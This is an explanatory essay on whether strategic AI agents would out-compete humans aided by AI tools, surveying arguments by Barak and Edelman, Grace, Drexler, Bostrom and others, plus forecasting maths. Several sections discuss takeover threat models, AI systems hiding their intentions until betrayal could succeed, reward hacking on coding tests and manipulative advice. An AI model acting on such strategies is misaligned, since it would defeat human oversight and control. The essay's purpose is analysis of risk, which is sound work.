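# Whether AI agents that can plan strategically would gain a decisive advantage over humans using other AI tools

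## What is being compared: AI agents, and humans who use AI tools

Many accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) might take control of the world from humans imagine a system that can plan far ahead, opposed by people as they are now. But by the time anyone could build such a system, people would probably have many other AI systems working for them. Critics of the takeover accounts therefore doubt that the planning system would have a large advantage. Their opponents reply that it could still win, for instance because it works faster or because people could not trust their own AI systems in a conflict. Both sides usually assume, for the sake of argument, that the planning system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals that conflict with those of the people it should serve. The likelihood of misalignment is a separate question from how large an advantage such a system would have, which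 is the subject of this dispute.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman compare two competing firms. One has a human chief executive who works with AI engineers and AI advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI systems. Both firms can use the same specialised systems, so they differ only in whether a human or an AI sets the strategy, and Barak and Edelman argue that the AI chief executive would have little or no edge there. They grant that an AI engineer may well dominate a human engineer who has no AI tools, so a human-led firm staffed with such human engineers would presumably lose to the same all-AI firm, however good its leadership.

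In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Grace (2022) calls human-level capability "a moving target" because people gain better tools over time. She writes that an AI system that made art on its own initiative would work much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who had image generators. For a takeover, the relevant comparison is with humanity at the time of the attempt, using whatever people have by then. This comparison assumes that useful AI tools will exist by the time the dangerous system does, and that people will be able to rely on them.

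### Tools, agents and strategy

In this debate, the distinction between a tool and an agent goes back to Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to take another. He writes that tools and agents both first calculate the action A that would maximise some parameter P, given data D. A tool then shows A to the user with a summary of the calculation, while an agent carries A out. The distinction does not depend on intelligence, and Karnofsky remarks that Google Maps is far better than he is at planning routes.

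Current systems rarely divide so neatly, so looser definitions work better. An AI tool does a bounded task or gives advice, while a human sets the larger goal and decides. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and acts without a human choosing each step. Goal-directedness comes in degrees. Grace imagines a range from a thermostat to a system that would buy research, influence the culture and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. On her account, goal-directedness automates "high-level strategizing". A system without it could do almost the same cognitive work, but a person would have to look at the objective, decide what to do about it and ask the system for each piece. People who keep those decisions and hand the rest to AI tools form a human-tool team, like the human chief executive's firm.

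Strategic reasoning means choosing and revising a course of action towards a distant goal while other actors respond. Planning a price war requires it, because the competitor will cut its prices too, but planning a drive across a city does not. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists "strategizing" among six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI system take control. The others are intelligence amplification (improving AI systems, including itself), social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Strategizing covers the planning, forecasting and priority-setting used to reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opposition. RAND's *AI as Strategist* similarly distinguishes hypothetical AI agents that are "strategic actors pursuing relative advantage for national governments" from today's agents, which are more like logistics or coding staff.

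Bostrom defines his superpowers relative to the abilities of others. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, applies the same test to all six, which is that the system's ability must substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Bostrom himself sets that bar for intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, but he measures strategizing against the skill of strategic rivals. An agent therefore needs more skill to have the strategizing superpower if its rivals plan with good AI advisers.

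Barak and Edelman also distinguish "short-term" from "long-term" AI, or short-horizon from long-horizon AI, by the system's goals. Picking a mix of stocks to maximise next week's return is a short-horizon goal, since anyone can check the result a week later. Finding a strategy to maximise a company's market value over the next decade is a long-horizon goal, since it takes years and involves many other actors, and nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has tried it. Barak and Edelman count designing a bridge as short-horizon work, even though the bridge has to stand for decades, because engineers can test the design for stability before construction starts.

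They also sort occupations this way, with engineers and scientists on the short side and the leaders of companies and countries on the long side. That part is less convincing. One reader objected beneath the essay that the mathematician Richard Hamilton had an outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before it was clear that the outline would be useful; Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. Long-horizon goals turn up inside technical professions too, and a team that gives all its research to short-horizon AI may still need someone to choose the research programme. (The "time horizon" that the evaluation organisation METR reports is a different quantity. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, and a task of many hours can have a result that someone can check at once.)

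Short-horizon AI is a wider class than tool AI because it includes systems that act, such as self-driving cars and programs that execute trades. A self-driving car makes thousands of choices without a human approving each one, so it is an agent for the length of the trip, but the trip is soon over and the passenger can judge how it went. To the firm that owns the car, it is still a tool, because a person chose the journey and its purpose. The phrase "humans with AI tools" can therefore make the human side sound weaker than it is. The human chief executive in the thought experiment may use large numbers of AI agents, as long as each has a bounded job and people decide the strategy.

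### Planning and acting can come apart

Barak and Edelman describe an "AI Advisor" that would have great strategic ability without being an agent with plans of its own. It simulates the effects of a decision and may recommend one, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and it explains the recommendation in terms of a measure that its users understand. The humans then decide. Their "AI CEO", by contrast, picks an entire strategy, and some of the steps may look like mistakes on their own. They compare this to a chess program that gives up its queen, where the only full explanation may be an enormous tree of moves and replies. A board that employed such a system would have to follow it blindly to get the benefit. Acting independently doesn't require strategic ability either, since a self-driving car acts by itself and has no long-run strategy.

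An agent needs a goal, an understanding of its situation, some capacity to plan and a means of acting. A human being has all four, while a company divides them among different people. Shareholders supply the goal, a return on their money. Managers know the situation, consultants may draw up the plan, and employees carry it out, often without knowing all the reasons for it. The company still competes, expands and responds to its rivals. People could combine AI systems in the same way, with one system gathering information, another proposing plans and several more acting on them, while a human committee keeps control of the goal.

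Separating planning from acting would in principle let humans use first-rate AI planning without handing control to an AI agent. But the engineering gap between a planning tool and a strategic agent may be small. On Karnofsky's description, the two differ only in whether the last instruction is to display the action or to execute it, so whoever builds an excellent planning tool has done most of the work of building an equally skilled agent. Grace also allows that it may prove impossible to train some capable systems without accidentally producing agents, in which case humans would lack an equally capable tool.

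### Some advantage, a large advantage and a decisive one

The claim that a strategic AI agent would beat humans with AI tools can mean any of three things, which require very different evidence.

Few critics deny the weakest claim, that agents would have some advantage. Grace says she is not arguing that humans might be better than AI systems. She argues that if the gap in capability is smaller, humans would lose control more slowly and could more easily prevent that loss. She thinks agents could do substantially better than humans with tools when events move fast, but that the difference might be slight on large, important tasks that leave time to consult a tool.

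A large advantage would be one that left any organisation with human strategists persistently behind. Barak and Edelman argue that the loss of human control requires an advantage of roughly this size. They say AI systems with long-term goals would have to "completely dominate" those without them in several key domains, so that a country or company that used only short-horizon AI would suffer "a severe competitive disadvantage". Their own conclusion varies in strength. In one place they expect that a long-term AI would probably have no "significant" advantage over humans with short-term AI, and in another that it would have no "insurmountable" one. An AI chief executive that reliably earned a tenth more than its human rivals would count against the first statement but not the second.

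The strongest claim is that agents would gain a decisive strategic advantage. This is Bostrom's term for a lead, in technology and other respects, large enough to achieve "complete world domination". He applied it first to competing AI projects, asking whether one could get that far ahead of the others, and then to an AI system acting against everyone. A company could outsell every competitor for twenty years without having such an advantage. The lead required also depends on the opposition. The *Decisive strategic advantage* entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism website, notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today.

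An agent could do terrible damage without gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, defines a "major strategic advantage" as one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". An AI system that wrecked civilisation and was destroyed in the process would have had a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one. He adds that a system might turn on its makers for a more modest aim than conquest, such as gaining room to act on its own before more powerful AI systems take over. So humans with AI tools might be able to prevent domination and still not be safe.

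In *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, benwr similarly proposes that people worried about AI agents should watch for "strategically superhuman" ones, which are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. Strategic action depends on an agent's situation as well as its intelligence, so a brilliant planner confined to a laptop, with no money or allies and no way of getting them, would not qualify.

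The stronger claims don't follow from the weaker ones without further argument. A small edge might compound over years, as an investor's does, and Grace accepts that AI systems only mildly more competent than humans working with tools might outcompete them in time. But the edge might just as well stay small, or disappear once the other side copied the method.

### What "early" excludes

An early strategic agent is one of the first AI agents that plans strategically as well as capable humans do, or somewhat better. It is much less capable than the superintelligence in Bostrom's book, which has all six superpowers and which he thinks might be to a human roughly what a human is to a beetle or a worm. His takeover scenario begins its covert phase only after the AI system has repeatedly improved its own design, and he assumes the system has no peers. The tools people have could make a great deal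 of difference against an early strategic agent, even if they may make little against the system Bostrom describes.

Barak and Edelman look beyond the early case and assume an AI system that performs far better than all of today's humans across many fields. They still doubt that it would have an overwhelming advantage in strategy. If they are right, their conclusion should also hold for weaker agents, other things being equal. But a good human record against the first strategic agents would be little evidence of how humans would do against later ones.

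The early period might also be short. In a model that Bostrom offers only as an illustration, a system's capacity doubles every 18 months until it contributes as much to its own improvement as everyone else combined. After that point, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capacity grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. The model assumes that improvement keeps getting easier as the system becomes more capable. If improvement gets harder instead, people could have years to build better tools and learn how early agents behave.

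### From tool AI to the two firms

The debate began as one about safety. In 2012 Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He objected that the institute assumed such AI would be an agent, and argued that a system in "tool mode" could be extremely useful and much safer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, both of the institute, published replies the same year. Bostrom's 2014 book gave the takeover argument its best-known form and much of its vocabulary. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI could arrive as a broad collection of services for bounded tasks, with no single agent at the centre. By 2022, when Grace and then Barak and Edelman wrote, the question had shifted from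 which kind of AI people ought to build to which side would prevail if both existed. These writers had little direct evidence. The systems they discuss include the text generator GPT-3, the image generator DALL-E and the game-playing program AlphaZero, none of which could pursue a goal in the outside world for days at a time.

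## The two arguments, premise by premise

The case for a limited advantage has four premises. No critic sets it out in quite this form, and each relies most on a different part of it.

1. People will have powerful AI tools before the first strategic agents appear, or at about the same time.
2. Those tools will supply most of what makes AI powerful.
3. Once both sides have the tools, extra skill at long-range strategy adds little.
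4. People will be able to rely on their tools, even in a conflict with an AI agent.

If all four premises hold, the gap between an early strategic agent and a team of humans using AI tools is too small to give the agent a decisive strategic advantage. The argument needs all four, because good tools don't help if they arrive after the agent has acted, and equal tools still leave a wide gap if strategy decides most contests. A false premise would reopen the question, but it wouldn't show that the agents win.

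### Tools for both sides

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives the fullest defence of the first premise. He objects to stories in which a superintelligent agent confronts people who have nothing comparable. His "comprehensive AI services" include one that develops new services. AI research consists of bounded tasks, so developers can automate it a piece at a time, and progress can accelerate without any one system rewriting itself. The capabilities needed to build a superintelligent agent would therefore let people build superintelligent services first, including strategic advice and security. Drexler usually writes that such services "will (or readily could)" come first, and the words in brackets weaken the premise considerably, because people could have the means to build a service and still not have built it when they need it.

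Drexler also uses the services to answer Bostrom. He coins "supercapability" for an ability that is enormous by present standards, such as designing software far better than any living engineer. A supercapability becomes one of Bostrom's superpowers only if everyone else lacks it, and superintelligence alone doesn't guarantee that. Barak, writing alone, makes the same point about weapons in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). North Korea has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, and he thinks it might well have ruled the world with them 200 years ago. Today it is a pariah state that ranks 178th in GDP per head.

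In her moving-target argument, Grace applies this reasoning to each new capability as it arrives. If people keep getting a tool version of whatever AI can do, an agent may never have an overwhelming lead on any important task, although she allows that an agent could gain one. She then lists three advantages that an agent could still keep.

Agents might have two advantages over humans using AI tools. First, there may be no tool equivalent to the agent, which would weaken Grace's argument the most. Second, an agent can take its final goal into account in all its work, while a tool that does one part of a larger job has no information about that goal. Suppose a company intends to leave a market within two years. An AI tool that plans the company's hiring there may recommend training staff for the long term unless someone mentions the exit. Managers can brief the tool, but only on the facts they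 think to include. Grace says these two advantages may or may not matter much.

Her third advantage is that using your own skill takes less effort than using a tool. She compares people who are good at mental arithmetic with people who have to get out a calculator. She guesses that the first group makes better rough estimates and buys cheaper groceries, but does no better at large financial decisions, because getting out a calculator adds very little to the time such a decision takes. That seems right for a single decision, but large projects contain many small ones. If consulting a tool takes one minute, 10,000 consultations would take about a week of work around the clock.

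### What an AI strategist would add

Barak and Edelman concentrate on the third premise. They argue that humans would lose control only if two hypotheses are both true. The first, which they accept for the sake of argument, is that there will be a powerful AI system with long-term goals. The second is that "in several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful". They consider the second hypothesis necessary because a misaligned system would have to be more powerful than future humans, who will have short-horizon AI to help them.

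Hypothesis 2 is less clearly necessary than they suggest. It concerns how useful different AI systems are to the people who use them. A long-horizon system could be no more useful to a company or an army than other AI systems, and still take control if people's own tools failed them or if attack was much easier than defence.

Barak and Edelman compare an AI adviser with an AI chief executive. A board can get any strategy that can be explained to it from the adviser, so an AI chief executive adds value only through strategies that work although nobody can explain them briefly. They see "little to no evidence" that such strategies succeed outside games, and they doubt that an experienced board would follow one on trust. They can't rule out that an AI chief executive might have superhuman intuition, making decisions that it couldn't justify but that turned out very well. But they add that the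 instincts of great chief executives are often about which measure to put first, such as market share over short-term profit, and an AI adviser could presumably recommend that too.

A commenter on their essay replied that an AI system needs to find only one incomprehensible strategy that works, so showing that most such strategies fail isn't enough. The reply is logically sound, but it is weaker against a claim about likelihood. At the outset, Barak and Edelman say only that they think their claims are more likely true than false.

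They expect little from extra strategic skill mainly because the distant future is hard to predict. They also argue that people may be able to extract useful short-horizon parts from a long-horizon system. Components of AlphaZero, for example, inspired improvements to Stockfish, a chess program with much hand-written code, and the latest Stockfish beat programs trained the way AlphaZero was. Checking a solution is also usually easier than finding one. Undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, which took thousands of years to discover. But easier checking helps humans only with plans that have a reasonably short justification, and the queen sacrifice in their own example has none.

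Barak and Edelman also argue that it is hard to train systems on long tasks. Suppose that a system receives a reward only after H steps, and that each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching a useful reward is then (1 − p)^H. If p is 1 per cent, the chance is about 37 per cent for a task of 100 steps and about 0.004 per cent for a task of 1,000. A chess program can return to a position and try another move, but nobody can rerun a company's last ten years. Barak and Edelman therefore expected developers to train powerful systems mainly on short tasks. Their argument concerns how soon capable AI strategists would arrive, and gives little reason to think that they would be weak once they had.

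Drexler addresses the same premise by asking why leaders would hand strategy over to AI systems. Speed decides many tactical exchanges, such as missile defence and financial trading, and he expects AI systems to control those directly. He thinks quality matters more than speed in strategy, and an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, from which a leader could choose quickly if necessary. Leaders can also approve fast responses in advance, as American planners have done with nuclear strategy, which they revise over decades although it provides for immediate retaliation. Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

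This explains why people could keep control of strategy without losing much, as long as they have time. But if their strategy lets AI systems respond flexibly in an emergency, they have already given up some of that control, and an emergency is when a hostile agent would be most dangerous.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a broader version of the third premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, while people remain in control of AI. They also argue that humans already perform close to the best possible level on many tasks, because the outcomes depend so much on chance. They therefore predict that AI systems will not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction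 about persuading people to act against their own interests. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call their outlook almost tautological, and remark that the opposing outlook can seem just as self-evident to those who hold it. The two predictions are more useful than the outlook because events can prove them wrong.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, argues that events have already refuted the predictions about forecasting and persuasion or soon will. If the forecasting prediction failed, it would weaken the case for the human side less than it might appear, because a team of humans using AI tools could consult an AI forecaster as easily as an agent could. Persuasion is different because people would be the targets. An agent that could reliably talk an official into granting access would gain an advantage that the official might not be able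 to cancel by using a similar tool. But the prediction covers only persuasion against people's own interests, so an AI system that won debates or raised more money for charity would not refute it.

### Reasons for trusting the tools

To support the fourth premise, Barak and Edelman argue that a system trained to do well on each short task separately has no reason to acquire a goal that spans many tasks, unless that goal also helps with the short ones. They imagine an AI programmer that earns a reward when its code passes a set of tests, and later begins to write the tests as well. It could write a faulty test, accept one low reward and collect high rewards from then on. They think it wouldn't, because its training rewarded each task by itself and never the total.

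They also doubt that such a system would change much through experience on the job. A worker takes in about 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) a year, by their estimate, whereas future AI systems would probably train on a trillion or so. That is equivalent to 500,000 years of work. (Their essay gives 5 million years, which appears to be a slip.)

In *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a response to the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Barak writes that current AI systems sometimes scheme, hack and lie. He adds that developers can often trace this behavior to details of the training, such as rewarding a system for passing coding tests. His earlier argument can still hold, because cheating on the test at hand requires no long-range plan. But people can't safely depend on a tool that cheats, even if it would never side with another AI system.

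Drexler proposes a way to address one form of the problem, manipulative advice. If developers optimise an AI adviser for its clients' results, it will tend to manipulate them into the choices that produce those results. Developers could instead optimise it to predict what would happen if the client took a given option, which would give it no incentive to influence the choice. He concedes that competition may still favour advisers that tell people what they like to hear.

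Drexler goes furthest in a section on why unaligned superintelligent agents "need not threaten world stability". He assumes that people have superintelligent services first and use them to prepare while nobody opposes them. AI systems would compete in simulations, with some designing attacks and others designing defences. The simulations could give the attackers better methods but the defenders far more resources, so any defence that passed would have a wide margin of safety. People would then deploy the best defences in advance, monitor the physical capabilities of anyone they had reason to distrust, and act to block threats. The plan doesn't require anyone to have aligned a superintelligent agent, and it would let people live alongside agents that don't share their values. Drexler calls it an abstract sketch that raises more questions than it can explore. It shows how a well-prepared world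 might be secure, but it doesn't estimate how likely people are to prepare.

### The case for quick domination

Those who expect strategic agents to win can accept that people will have good tools. Their argument has four premises.

1. An agent can use the same tools as people, so having the tools doesn't put people ahead.
2. People slow their own teams down, because someone has to read, discuss and approve what the tools produce.
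3. In a conflict the tools may fail, or may work for the other side.
4. A modest lead can grow quickly, or can be enough for an attack that nobody can reverse.

Unlike the critics' premises, these don't all have to be true. Slow humans and unreliable tools are separate reasons an agent might get ahead, and either could be enough. The fourth premise is necessary, because without it the agent would have a lead but no way to turn it into control.

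Barak and Edelman accept the first premise, since both firms in their thought experiment use the same specialised systems. How much these shared tools narrow the gap depends on how they combine with strategy. Suppose that a human strategist adds 10 units to a firm's performance and an AI strategist adds 20, while the tools add 90 to each firm. The totals are 100 and 110, so the AI firm performs only 10% better even though its strategist contributes twice as much. But if the tools multiply the strategist's contribution, the AI firm performs twice as well however good the tools become. The critics assume that the contributions roughly add. That seems reasonable for AI engineers whose products sell on their merits, but less so for a thousand AI systems whose work is worthless unless someone points them at the right target, as in much of intelligence work and war.

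The two sides disagree less about the second premise than they appear to. Grace concedes that agents would have an advantage when events move fast, and Drexler concedes that AI systems would have tactical control. They disagree with the pessimists about how much of a struggle for control would happen fast.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the best-known argument for the third premise, although it is about superintelligence in general. They argue that researchers can test AI systems only before the systems are capable of killing everyone, but the systems have to behave well afterwards, when betrayal would succeed. They compare this to making a co-worker called Bob mock dictator of a town to see whether he should be dictator of the country. Bob's good behaviour proves little, since the townspeople can still beat him up or refuse him the job, and he has no option comparable to commanding an army.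 The same doubt applies to AI tools. People would have tested them in years when siding against humans was hopeless, and would be relying on them when it first became feasible.

Barak replies that there would be a series of Bobs, first working as interns, then managing teams, and perhaps later running a town or a province. For the series to reach the final stage undetected, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while remaining imperfect at everything else. He therefore expects visible failures of growing size long before one that kills everyone. One of his readers answers that a capable system would wait, because it would recognise that a moderate disaster would get it shut down. The failures people saw would then come mainly from systems too weak or careless to hide them. Those failures would still help people improve their tools, but they would be a poor guide to whether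 the most capable systems were loyal.

For the fourth premise, Bostrom relies mainly on self-improvement, through which his agent gains the rest of its superpowers. The essay *The Problem* makes the same step in more general terms, arguing that there is no ceiling at human level and that systems with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to ones that far surpass people in economic, scientific and military ability. Drexler's own report partly supports this. He accepts that AI research done by AI could open a large gap between the leading developer and the second, and that such a lead in critical tasks could be decisive. Unlike Bostrom, he expects the gap to be between organisations with better or worse tools, rather than between an agent and everyone else.

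According to Barak, runaway improvement would require training each new, more capable generation of AI to take only c times as much computation as training the last, where c is less than 1. If the first generation takes eight months and c is one half, the second takes four months, the third two, and the entire series ends within 16 months. He doubted in 2025 that AI was on this path, because progress had come mostly from using more computation, which requires chips, power and data centres. He and Edelman had argued in 2022 that "scaling laws", which relate a system's performance to its data and computation, might limit what a system could gain by rewriting its own software.

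An agent might not need runaway improvement. Grace's summary of the standard case for AI risk, which she goes on to criticise, includes the possibility that highly destructive ideas are available to minds only slightly better than human ones. She also distinguishes a rapid route to control from a gradual one, in which AI systems accumulate power and resources over a long period because they are better at getting them. The gradual route needs no decisive attack or sudden leap in ability. It would still leave people without control of the future, but it would give them time to respond.

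Karnofsky recommended building tools in a 2012 essay but later became very concerned about the danger from agents. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, he recalls having argued that there is a large risk of AI systems trying to defeat all of humanity combined, and succeeding. He thinks this is likely unless people take specific countermeasures, but he rejects the view that humanity is doomed if such AI arrives soon. Yudkowsky and Soares are far less hopeful. *Book Review* restates their thesis that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques and under conditions anything like today's.

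That thesis is about superintelligence, so it applies to an early strategic agent only on the further assumption that the early period is too short for people to make use of it. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate such a short transition with a fictional AI called Sable, which develops its own goals while working on hard mathematical problems during a 16-hour run on 200,000 processors. Barak objects that the run is a small addition to an enormous amount of earlier training, and he doesn't believe that an alignment method would work one day and fail completely the next.

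### Where the two cases conflict

The two arguments conflict most sharply over whether there is a range of ability in which AI is strong enough to help people against a strategic agent and still safe to rely on. The limited-advantage case requires such a range. As Barak reads them, Yudkowsky and Soares leave almost no room for it when they discuss using AI for alignment research, because they treat an AI system as either too weak to help much or already too clever and dangerous to trust. Barak thinks AI skills are too uneven for that, since a system can be far better than people at one task and worse at another. If he is right, people could use tools that are, for example, superhuman at finding flaws in software but poor at deceiving anyone. This would narrow the disagreement but not settle it, because people would still need to know which tools had which weaknesses.

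The arguments also conflict directly over whether a small lead would grow. Diminishing returns to strategic skill and hard limits on self-improvement would keep it small, but the pessimists expect it to become large. Both effects might occur in different areas. Forecasts about the next decade may barely improve while AI research speeds up enormously, and an agent ahead in research could gain control without being especially good at forecasting.

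Grace distinguishes contests from tasks such as designing forks, where people may already have obtained most of the value and a much better designer has little left to add. Success in a contest depends on being better than the opponent, so additional skill keeps its value for as long as the opponent keeps trying. But if both sides improve together, neither gains. She imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing brilliant AI defence lawyers, with results much as before. The strategy-stealing assumption is that humans with aligned AI can keep up in this way by copying any strategy for gaining influence that a misaligned AI could use. Paul Christiano, the researcher who proposed it, also listed ways it could fail.

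Other parts of the two cases could both be true. The tools could supply nearly all of AI's power, as the critics believe, and the agents could use them too. An AI chief executive could be no better than a human at judging markets and still win a fast conflict. An agent that earned only slightly more than its human rivals might be able to release a pathogen that nobody could contain. So we could learn little about the danger of attack from the success of human-led firms, and a successful attack wouldn't prove that AI systems were better strategists.

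### How the critics' views have changed

In 2023 Drexler wrote that language models had made general agents easier to build than he had supposed. He expected someone to build them, even though AI services made them less valuable, and he still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be better or safer than a set of task-focused systems. In his original report he had envisaged specialised systems for specialised services. A single general model can now serve as a translator, a programmer or a planner, depending on how people adapt and instruct it. This makes it less certain that tools will arrive much earlier than agents, because the two may be versions of the same model. It also makes the tools' reliability less certain, because a hidden fault in the agent might also be present in the tools people use against it.

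Barak's argument has changed further. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* he expected AI to reach roughly human-level generality in technical terms within two to four years, and superhuman ability in a growing number of areas over a similar period. He also rejected the idea of a clear interval between the first expert-level AI researchers and the wide deployment of powerful agents, so people couldn't count on having the best tools first. If the only superintelligence wanted to destroy humanity, he wrote, "we'd be doomed". He thinks people could survive among many such systems as long as the aligned ones, which work on defence, outweigh the unaligned ones. In 2022 he and Edelman had thought that human strategists with short-horizon AI would be a match for a long-horizon system. His argument now depends on people successfully aligning other superintelligences to defend them, and therefore on the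 fourth premise rather than the third.

Later in 2025, in his response to Yudkowsky and Soares, Barak wrote that he expected AI to keep improving continuously at long-term planning and action. He granted that once AI systems are deeply embedded in infrastructure, they could cause damage as severe as extinction if all of them suddenly acted maliciously together. But he still disagreed with the book, arguing that it ignores humans augmented with AI or treats their AI systems as insignificant, although steady progress would also strengthen people's defences and their research on control. He gave examples of evidence that might support the other side, such as AI systems crossing a threshold beyond which they behaved completely strategically. Edelman did not co-write these later pieces, so they show only how Barak's views have changed.

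Barak was more cautious about both growth and reliability in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026). He wrote that AI systems were becoming better aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. He also saw a possible acceleration in AI progress as developers began using AI to speed up AI development.

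## How much better planning is worth when the future is hard to predict

Barak and Edelman expect little from superhuman strategy mainly because of their Claim 1, that "there are diminishing returns to information-processing skills with longer horizons". They reason from weather forecasting. A detailed simulation of the atmosphere predicts tomorrow's weather far better than a rule of thumb does, but for a day three months away it does no better than the seasonal average, which anyone can look up. They think macroeconomic forecasting behaves similarly, and expect the same of most complex real-life situations. As the horizon lengthens, the error of a detailed forecast grows until it matches that of some simple rule, and beyond that point extra skill makes no difference.

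Skill also adds little at very short range. Barak and Edelman quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip "clocklike" questions, where a rule of thumb gets close to the right answer, and "cloud-like" ones, where even good statistical models fail. He recommends the "Goldilocks zone" between the two, where Barak and Edelman expect AI to be most useful. But they illustrate this claim with what they call a cartoon, drawn without data, so it doesn't show how far ahead the zone extends for wars, markets or elections. If the zone ends after a few weeks, people lose little by keeping strategy for themselves, but if it extends to ten years, an AI strategist might foresee much that its rivals miss.

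### What a better view of the present buys

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that a forecaster's picture of the present contains an error e0, and that the error grows at a rate λ, so that after a time t it equals e0·exp(λt). The forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerance. Setting the two equal and solving for the time gives

usable forecast = (1/λ) · ln(tolerance / e0).

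Suppose that forecast errors double every month, and that a planner can tolerate an error 64 times as large as the one it starts with. Its forecasts last six months, because six doublings make 64. A rival that measures the present a thousand times more accurately can forecast about 16 months ahead, since a factor of 1,000 is roughly ten doublings. A millionfold improvement would extend that to 26 months. Each additional thousandfold gain in accuracy adds ten months, and is likely to be harder to achieve than the one before.

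The formula supports Claim 1, but a better planner could still gain an advantage in two ways. First, ten extra months may be worth a lot to a company that has to order parts before a shortage. Second, the formula treats λ as fixed, so it covers only better measurement. If the planner found something else to predict, where forecast errors grew half as fast, its forecasts would last twelve months instead of six. Achieving that through better measurement alone would take a 64-fold improvement.

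Reducing the starting error may extend weather forecasts by less than the formula implies. Very small errors grow faster than larger ones because small eddies change more quickly than large weather systems, which meteorologists call the "butterfly effect". Suppose that halving the starting error extends a forecast by one day, and each further halving extends it by half as much as the one before. Then no number of halvings could extend the forecast by more than two days. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite an estimate that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes only to about 15 days.

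Vonich and Hakim challenged that limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the recorded state of the atmosphere to bring GraphCast's forecast closer to the weather that followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86%. For a subset of starting times, they fitted the forecasts to 32 days of weather, and the forecasts kept useful skill for 27.5 days. But no forecaster could have made these adjustments at the time, because they required knowing the weather of the following weeks. The adjustments also transferred poorly to another model, Pangu-Weather, where they cut the error at four days by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

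In a later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim adjusted GraphCast itself instead of the starting conditions. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got from adjusting the starting conditions. Allowing a different adjustment to the model for each day reduced it by 87%, but they could not tell how much of that came from overfitting, where the adjustments fit one stretch of weather and are useless for any other. They are now less certain that their earlier 30-day result shows the atmosphere is predictable for that long.

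*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI weather models forecast so well because their training data leave out small, fast processes. A model therefore learns how those processes usually affect large weather systems without reproducing their rapid growth of errors. In a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, AI models trained on coarse data about the slow variables predicted them roughly seven times as accurately as models trained on everything. Similarly, the version of Pangu-Weather that advances 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version that advances one hour at a time.

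Strategists, too, can often ignore detail. A general needs to know whether the enemy will run short of fuel, not where each enemy soldier will be next month. Barak and Edelman could take the weather result as support, since the coarser description gave better forecasts. But it took neural networks and about 40 years of weather records to find out how the large systems behave when the small ones are left out. Even a description that omits much of the detail can therefore be one that no unaided person would have found.

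### Trends that keep going

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the essay misapplies chaos theory. Many chaotic systems, such as the weather, stay within fixed bounds, and in the long run the chance of finding them in any given state doesn't depend on where they started. Resources and technology don't behave this way. Economic output has been growing for centuries without settling around a fixed average, and Kosoy thinks the physical limits are far enough away to leave an AI ample room for a long-term planning advantage.

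Barak answered that the future has two parts. One keeps changing in a predictable way, as growth does, and is best captured by a fairly simple rule. The other is chaotic and amounts to noise over a long period. He said mathematical theorems show that complicated rules are more sensitive to noise than simple ones, so simple rules should account for most of the accuracy in the long run. Kosoy thought the argument was suspect unless Barak made it more rigorous.

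Suppose one policy makes an economy grow by 12% a year and another by 10%. After 20 years, the ratio between the two results is (1.12/1.10)^20, or about 1.43. If good and bad years affect both economies equally, this ratio is the same however much growth varies from year to year. If instead each economy has its own random shocks of around 10% a year, the better policy is ahead only 55% of the time after one year, but about 72% of the time after 20 years. This is because the expected gap grows in proportion to time, while the accumulated noise grows only with its square root. The prediction that the 12% policy will be ahead therefore becomes more reliable over longer periods, unlike a weather forecast.

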